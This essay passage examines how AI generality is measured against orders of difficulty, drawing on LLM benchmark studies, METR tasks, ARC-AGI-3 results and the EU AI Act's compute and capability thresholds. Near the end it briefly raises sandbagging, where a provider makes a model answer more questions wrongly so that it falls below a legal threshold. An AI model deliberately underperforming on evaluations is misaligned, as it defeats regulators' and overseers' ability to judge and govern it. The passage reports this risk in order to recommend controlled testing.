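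The order of difficulty looks doubtful for the rats. In each trial, a rat had to tell a new odour from one it had met before, and by the end of the longest sessions it had met 71. Most of the rats' curves were nearly flat. Success declined slightly as the odours accumulated, but memory did not seem to reach a limit at any particular number.

Researchers often score this task by the rat's span, the number of correct choices in a row from the start, minus one. That makes sense if rats are perfect up to a limit and fail beyond it. But the span depends only on when the rat makes its first error. A rat that was right 90% of the time, however many odours it had met, would have an average span of about 8, even though it would be just as accurate after 70 odours.

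Guessing may also have flattened the curves. A rat that chose perfectly up to the middle of the list and then guessed between two odours would have a normalised generality of only 0.67, unless the analysts corrected for guessing. Even so, something other than the number of odours, perhaps the similarity between them, probably determined most of the errors. Ranking the same trials by similarity would show whether the errors follow that order more closely.

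In the object recognition test, people, macaques and neural networks saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it contained. People were the most general, followed by one of the networks. People and macaques always scored above 0.6 on the least distorted pictures, but none of the networks did so consistently. These networks date from 2018 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current image recognition. The test also covered only a small range of difficulties.

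Programs can closely follow an order of difficulty that suits the information they use. The 419 programs in the last row of the table sorted iris flowers into three species from four measurements. A flower counted as hard if many of the ten most similar flowers in the data belonged to other species. The programs' average of 0.75 is the highest in the table. However, this measure of difficulty isn't fully independent of the distribution, because adding flowers to the data could change which ten are most similar.

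The paper reports an even higher average, 0.91, for tests on people, chimpanzees and orangutans. The difficulty levels in these tests came from a reference set of scores, and participants passed a level by beating a certain share of them. Anyone who beats 80% of the scores on a test has also beaten 60% of them, so success within each test has to follow the order of difficulty. That makes the 0.91 much weaker evidence of a shared order than the 0.45 for letter series.

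### Language models and what people expect to be easy

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4. The study shares its lead author with ADeLe. For each of five kinds of question, the researchers looked for a property that matched how hard people expected a question to be. They counted carries for sums of up to 100 digits and letters for anagrams. They then used these properties to estimate the percentage of people who would fail each question. The estimate was 18% for the anagram "efe" and 97% for "elmtweoascnednkg".

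One of the five properties, used for geography questions, was how little known a city is. Unlike the number of carries in a sum, this depends on the distribution of tasks, because a city is little known when people rarely come across it.

All of the models did worse as difficulty rose, and the correlations were high except for one family of models on addition. The human order of difficulty therefore predicted much of the models' performance, but the models weren't reliable even on the easiest questions. After allowing for guessing, no model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% right at the lowest level of difficulty on any of the five kinds of question. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and it came close to perfect results on easy questions only in science.

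Zhou and colleagues describe models that could add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail when a user wrote "Add 3913 and 92". The same model might answer correctly if the user wrote "3913 + 92 =" instead. The sum is the same in both prompts, so no difficulty scale based on the numbers can account for the difference. Such failures are good evidence that the model lacked generality. A revised order of difficulty could account for them only by treating the wording as part of the difficulty.

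Training models to follow instructions made them answer correctly more often, but it made their errors match less closely what people find difficult. These models were less likely than earlier ones to decline to answer, and they gave more wrong answers that looked sensible. A user who relied on a model's success with hard sums would therefore have had little warning that it could fail an easy one.

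Models have improved greatly since then, but a stronger model isn't necessarily reliable on every easy task. Despite its 12-hour time horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 failed some of METR's tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. METR's tasks differ from those in the 2024 study, so comparing the results can't show how fast the problem is shrinking.

### An order made from language models' own results

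If human difficulty poorly predicts which questions are hard for models, a tester can rank questions by the models' results instead. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this for six benchmarks in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They took the results of between 4,354 and 5,870 language models on each benchmark from a public leaderboard, then used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of every question.

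To check the order, the researchers tested Qwen3 models, which hadn't contributed to it. The models' accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. This suggests that at least roughly the same questions are hard for different language models. The similarity may be partly due to shared origins, because leaderboards like this one contain many variants of the same few models, probably including Qwen3's predecessors.

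Kordi and colleagues then compared their order with measures based on people. A rank correlation of 1 means that two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other. Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | Human-based measure | Rank correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Length of the answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
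| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR | Length of the answer | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro | Length of the answer | −0.28 |

Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a question hard for language models differs from what makes it hard for people. That may be true, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. A long answer isn't necessarily hard for a person to find, and none of the measures in the table records how many people answered a question correctly. The human-based measures also didn't consistently agree with one another, so they can't all match the order of difficulty for people.

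The correlation also depends on how widely the questions range in difficulty. The 2024 study found high correlations on sums of 1 to 100 digits and anagrams of 3 to 20 letters. GSM8K contains only school-level word problems. If all the questions in a benchmark are similarly difficult, small differences between people and models can hide an order of difficulty that they share over a wider range.

*RIDE* (2025), a paper on making maths questions harder for language models, offers a closer comparison. It estimated the difficulty of 2,000 maths questions from the results of 35 models, and these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.34 with people's difficulty ratings. The paper's other measure of agreement implies that, for two questions with different human ratings, the models' results put them in the same order as the ratings a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People's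 ratings can also misjudge how difficult people find a question, but this comparison is better evidence of a real difference than answer length is.

Memorisation could account for some of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues can't rule out that the models saw some of the questions during training. A hard question that thousands of models had memorised would look easy in their results, and the order of difficulty would partly reflect how often questions appear online.

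### Whether training at one difficulty helps at others

Kordi and colleagues also used their order to study training. They divided each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group, and measured how its accuracy changed on the other nine. They repeated this for every group with seven models, which ranged from about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest group did well on other easy groups, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made models worse at the easy ones. On another benchmark's school science questions, training on any group barely changed performance on the others. GSM8K was a partial exception, where training on one group helped Qwen2.5 models on others but didn't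 help Llama models on most groups.

These results show how a system can lose generality while the order of difficulty stays fixed. A developer who trains a model only on very hard problems may raise its scores at the top of the scale and lower them at the bottom, which would flatten the model's characteristic curve. Kordi and colleagues conclude that testers can't infer success on easy questions from success on hard ones, and should keep easy questions in their benchmarks.

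The groups may differ in content as well as in difficulty. If the hardest tenth of BBH comes mostly from a few of its tasks, training on that tenth teaches the model those tasks, and it may get worse at the rest for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Repeating the experiment within a single task would separate the two effects. For example, a researcher could train one model to multiply 5-digit numbers and another to multiply 10-digit numbers, then test each on the other length.

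### Looking for features that make tasks harder for AI

Many of METR's tasks are consistently harder or easier for AI models than their human times suggest. If a recognisable feature explained the difference, testers could correct the scale. In 2026, an analyst with support from METR looked for such features by comparing the average success rates of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex with the rates that METR's curves predict from human time.

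GPT-5.4 then explored each task and graded it on about 25 features, most of them yes-or-no. They included whether a solver could check its own score with little effort, whether the task needed a new idea, and whether it resembled tasks that AI developers probably train on. Before seeing the full results, the analyst named the three features that seemed most promising.

All three had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. The only feature in the wider set with a significant effect in the expected direction was whether a solver could complete the task by combining approaches it already knew. That effect was barely significant, and on only one of three statistical measures.

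GPT-5.4's ratings may have hidden a real effect. The analyst checked only some of them, and GPT-5.4 could only guess which tasks resembled those another company's models were trained on. It also had no sample solutions, which might have shown how much new thinking a task required. Nearly all of the tasks were software problems that a program could mark, so comparing them won't reveal whether being easy to mark helps AI. Ordering tasks by human time may therefore still be wrong for AI, but the analyst didn't find a simple way to correct it.

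### Games that people solved and AI models didn't

The widest gap between people and AI models was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract, turn-based games. The games have no instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and that people can solve every game. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%.

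These two figures exaggerate the gap between a typical person and a model. People solved every game as a group, but individuals may have failed some of the games they tried. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs, so 0.50% doesn't mean that the model completed one game in 200. But the gap is so large that it would remain under almost any scoring method.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had closed much or nearly all of it, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other one, the Provider Adapter harness, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. These are Astra's scores on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish:

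| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the second harness and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels. The model and the games were the same in both columns, so much of Astra's trouble with the standard harness came from the conditions of the test. A person who forgot everything between moves except a few notes would also find the games harder. A difficulty order based on people with normal memory needn't hold for a solver without it.

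Memory doesn't fully explain the earlier failures. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The model could evidently read the screen and make moves, but its strategy for the first game didn't transfer to the second. That looks like a lack of generality, though a test on two games can't show how common the problem was.

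In July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a custom system called Tycho with 100% on the public demonstration games, which its builders could study in advance. Astra's results on unpublished games are therefore more informative than a perfect score on published ones.

The rise from 0.50% to 99.9% within six months is evidence against the idea that these games are inherently hard for machines. It is less clear that the newer models became more general. Keeping the test games private stops developers from training on those exact games, but they can still train on similar ones, which could close this gap without closing others. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

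### How to tell a wrong order from a lack of generality

Normalised generality compares a system's results with an order of difficulty, so it can't show which of the two is at fault when they don't match. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat an individual's normalised generality as a property of that individual, but they treat the average over a group as a sign of how much of the group's behaviour the difficulty scale explains.

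A tester can make any system look perfectly general by reordering tasks so that everything it solves ranks as easy and everything it fails ranks as hard. For the calculator that multiplies only even numbers, this would make 3 × 5 harder than the product of two long even numbers. A new order is a serious alternative only if the tester fixes it in advance and it then predicts results on new instances better than the old order did.

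Comparing systems with different designs and training could provide a stronger test. If they all fail the same instances that people find easy, those instances may be hard for machines in general. If each system fails different ones, it is more likely that the order holds and each system has its own gaps. Kordi and colleagues found agreement between models, but most language models learn from similar text, so they may share gaps.

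Further training could help separate a shared gap from real difficulty. A tester could take two kinds of problem that a model fails, one easy for people and one hard, and train a copy of the model on each, using equal amounts of training. If the copy trained on the easy kind learned much faster and could then solve new problems of that kind, the model had probably just lacked practice. If the easy kind took more training and computation to learn, the human order would be wrong for that model.

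For ARC-AGI-3, a tester could rank the levels by the share of people who completed them and check which levels successive models solved first. If the models of spring and summer 2026 mostly solved the levels that nearly everyone completes, the order of difficulty was similar for models and people. If their early successes were scattered across the ranking, the human order was a poor predictor of which levels these models could solve. Astra's near-perfect score can't show which is true, because a system that solves everything is consistent with any order of difficulty.

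## Deciding whether an AI model is general-purpose under European law

Researchers can describe an AI model with a curve or a profile and let readers judge how general it is, but regulators need a yes or a no. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, attaches duties to "general-purpose AI models". With some exceptions for open-source models, anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce these duties with fines from August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

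Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It must also be usable in other systems, and models used only for research or prototyping before release don't count. The definition doesn't specify how hard the tasks have to be or how many make a wide range.

### Parameters and training compute as substitutes

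Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, uses a model's size and training as a substitute for measuring its generality. A model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, for instance by predicting the next word of a text.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training data, so a billion-parameter model passes this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

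The draft guidelines had set the limit at $10^{22}$, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission raised it after deciding that its examples of smaller models, which came from academic and non-profit research, weren't typical of the models the Act should cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used enough compute to meet the higher limit and another 126 that might have.

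The main argument for using compute is that providers can estimate it without running any tests. The Commission considered it infeasible to list the capabilities and tasks that a general-purpose model must master, and it describes compute as an imperfect proxy. It therefore allows exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took $10^{24}$ operations, and a model below the limit is general-purpose if it proves to be general. Anyone claiming an exception still has to show how general the model is, and the guidelines give examples but no way to measure this.

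### Measuring how difficult a task the model can handle

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose such a measurement. They wrote the study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it doesn't state the Commission's position.

They start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities and keep four domains that they consider most relevant:

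- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They leave out planning, memory and modelling other minds, among others, and accept that someone could defend a different selection.

The tester first defines what is under test, including any tools the model may use, and excludes models that can't take instructions for varied tasks, such as chess engines. The remaining models answer questions from ADeLe, a test battery in which each question is rated for its demands, and which some of the study's authors helped build. In each of four domains, the model's capability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. A model that works in several formats, such as text and speech, needs to show competence in only one of them. A rule then combines the four capabilities into a yes-or-no answer on whether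 the model is general-purpose.

Burden and colleagues reject the simpler method of averaging a model's accuracy over several benchmarks. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how many questions a model can get right by guessing, so the same score on two benchmarks can reflect different levels of ability. Errors in the answer key can also keep a perfect model from scoring 100%, which hides differences between the strongest models.

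Comparing the model with an average person doesn't solve the problem, because the average doesn't show how much people differ. Suppose a model scores 40% on two tests, and the average person scores 50% on both. If everyone scores 50% on the first test, the model did worse than everyone, but if people's scores on the second are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the model beat 40% of them.

The study therefore proposes calibrating the demand levels on people, so that about one person in 1,000 would reach level 3. Testers would try a few hundred questions per domain on people recruited online, then extrapolate to levels that too few people reach to test directly. They would also have to decide which people to recruit, because the levels would depend on that choice.

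### How the combining rule can change the answer

Suppose an uneven model scores 5 in attention, comprehension and abstraction but only 2 in reasoning. Burden and colleagues consider three ways to average such scores:

$$\text{arithmetic}=\frac{5+5+5+2}{4}=4.25$$

$$\text{geometric}=\sqrt[4]{5\times5\times5\times2}\approx3.98$$

$$\text{harmonic}=\frac{4}{\frac15+\frac15+\frac15+\frac12}\approx3.64$$

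If the threshold is 4.0, the uneven model is general-purpose only under the arithmetic mean, where its strengths make up for its weak reasoning. The harmonic mean penalises a low score most. A model that scores 3.9 in every domain also averages 3.9 under all three formulas, so it ranks below the uneven model on the arithmetic and geometric means but above it on the harmonic mean.

Regulators could instead count the domains in which a model reaches the threshold. The uneven model qualifies if they require three of the four domains, but not if they require all four. The even model fails in both cases because it falls just short of the threshold in every domain.

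The geometric and harmonic means also depend on where the difficulty scale has its zero, which remains unsettled for ADeLe. If the uneven model's reasoning score were 2.1, its geometric mean would be 4.03 and it would pass the threshold of 4.0. Renumbering the scale so that every level, including the threshold, is one lower would change the scores to 4, 4, 4 and 1.1. The geometric mean would then be 2.90, and the same model would fail to reach the new threshold of 3.0.

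The arithmetic mean doesn't have this problem, since it falls by exactly one along with the threshold. But it treats one level of attention as equal to one level of comprehension, and the attempt to calibrate ADeLe on human test results gave little support for that. Counting passes requires neither assumption, as long as each domain has its own threshold. This is a good reason to prefer it, although it treats a model just below a threshold the same as one far below.

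### Which of 15 models would qualify

Burden and colleagues tried these rules on the same 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek that the ADeLe study used. They used ADeLe's existing levels, without the proposed calibration to people.

The choice of mean made almost no difference, because most of the models were about equally strong in every domain. The study varied the threshold from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and its published averages put the same models above each of the 17 thresholds whichever mean is used. LLaMA-3.2-90B would have passed a threshold of 3.6 on its arithmetic mean (3.63) but not on its harmonic mean (3.58).

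Changing the threshold had a much larger effect:

| Threshold | Models that qualify | Models lost since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8 of 15 | |
| 3.5 | 8 of 15 | none |
| 3.75 | 5 of 15 | LLaMA-3.1-405B, LLaMA-3.2-90B, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B |
| 4.0 | 4 of 15 | GPT-4o |
| 4.5 | 1 of 15 | o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B and 32B |

Burden and colleagues don't prescribe a threshold, but they suggest that 4.0 fits regulatory expectations and matches what users regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. Their table lists GPT-4o's average as 3.90, so it would not meet that threshold.

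LLaMA-3.1-405B scores 3.73, so it would also fail a threshold of 4.0. Meta used about $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations to train it. Above $10^{25}$, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and adds further duties. The threshold would therefore exempt a model large enough to fall under the Act's strictest rules, which is hard to reconcile with the law's purpose. LLaMA-3.2-1B has just over a billion parameters, enough to meet the size criterion in Recital 98, but scores only 1.61.

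The study also mentions a human-normed score of 50% as a possible pass mark. If this means a question that half of all people can answer, it corresponds to level 0.3 on a scale where one person in $10^l$ can answer a question at level $l$. All 15 models reach that level, including Babbage-002, whose average is 0.57. At level 4.0, one person in 10,000 can answer. Both levels are possible readings of "competently", and the Act doesn't settle which is closer to its meaning.

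The scores also depend on which domains are chosen. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B scores 4.13, ahead of LLaMA-3.1-405B, which has almost 30 times as many parameters. None of the four domains covers factual knowledge, where larger models have an advantage, so adding a knowledge domain could reverse the order of these two models.

Burden and colleagues counted the domains each model passed, instead of averaging across domains. When a model had to pass every domain, the number that qualified as general-purpose fell quickly as the threshold rose. They suggest that requiring three of the four domains might be reasonable, since even strong models have weak areas. Requiring one more domain changed whether several models qualified.

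### Counting kinds of task instead

Other definitions focus on how many kinds of task a system can do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) define generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" in *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI". They set the thresholds by comparison with skilled adults. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the 50th percentile for "competent", the 90th for "expert" and the 99th for "virtuoso".

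Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality from 0 to 5 by how many domains a system covers. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is at level 1, and Waymo's self-driving car is at level 2. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are at level 3 because they succeed across domains that involve different cognitive abilities. Level 4 requires a system to cover most human cognitive domains, and level 5 requires it to cover all of them.

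A model that could only do 10,000 things any six-year-old can do, such as adding 1 and 2, naming the colour of grass or finishing a nursery rhyme, could reach level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale, alongside Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is because its tasks involve numbers, facts and language, and the scale doesn't specify how hard the tasks must be. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the complexity of a system's goals separately, and the model would score far lower than Claude on that measure. A law that referred only to generality would not distinguish between them.

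The percentiles that Morris and colleagues use don't exclude the model either. Nearly every skilled adult can add 1 and 2, so the model ties with all of them, which gives it no clear percentile. If matching the median is enough, the model is competent at all 10,000 tasks. Morris and colleagues would still not call it general, because they also expect a general system to learn new skills and handle tasks that matter in real life. These requirements exclude the model because of the choice of tasks, rather than its percentile on them.

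Counting tasks also requires deciding where one task ends and another begins. Adding two single-digit numbers could be one task or 100, one for each pair of digits. Burden and colleagues point out that the meaning of "wide range" depends on this choice. With their method, the model that matches a six-year-old gets a low score in every domain, and another 10,000 nursery rhymes wouldn't raise those scores.

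Comparison with people is still a weak point of these definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, finds that the link between percentiles and levels in "Levels of AGI" needs to be specified further. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI from 0% to 100% by comparing it with a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to "Levels of AGI", concludes that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance.

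### What difficulty leaves for regulators to decide

With a sound difficulty scale, regulators could ignore how many easy tasks a model can do. Once models have mastered a benchmark, regulators could also replace it without moving the legal threshold, because the new questions would have ratings on the same scale.

They would still have to choose the domains, the threshold and the rule for combining results. The success rate is also a policy choice. Burden and colleagues take 50% from psychology, where it is convenient for locating a person's limit, but nobody would call an accountant competent if she got half of her clients' tax returns wrong. Tools matter too, since a calculator can raise a model's score for quantitative reasoning without any change to the model.

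A legal threshold also gives providers a reason to want low scores. A company whose model is just above the threshold could avoid the duties by making the model get a few more questions wrong, so the study recommends controlled testing conditions. A threshold based on compute has an advantage, because wrong answers don't change how much compute was used.

No regulator appears to have adopted the method. In October 2025, three months after the Commission published its guidelines, the Joint Research Centre announced the study as one of six that it expects to inform policy. The experts had already contributed to the consultation on the guidelines, but the Commission still chose to use compute. In a footnote, it leaves open whether it will take benchmarks into account in future. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative ruling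 on what "significant generality" means.
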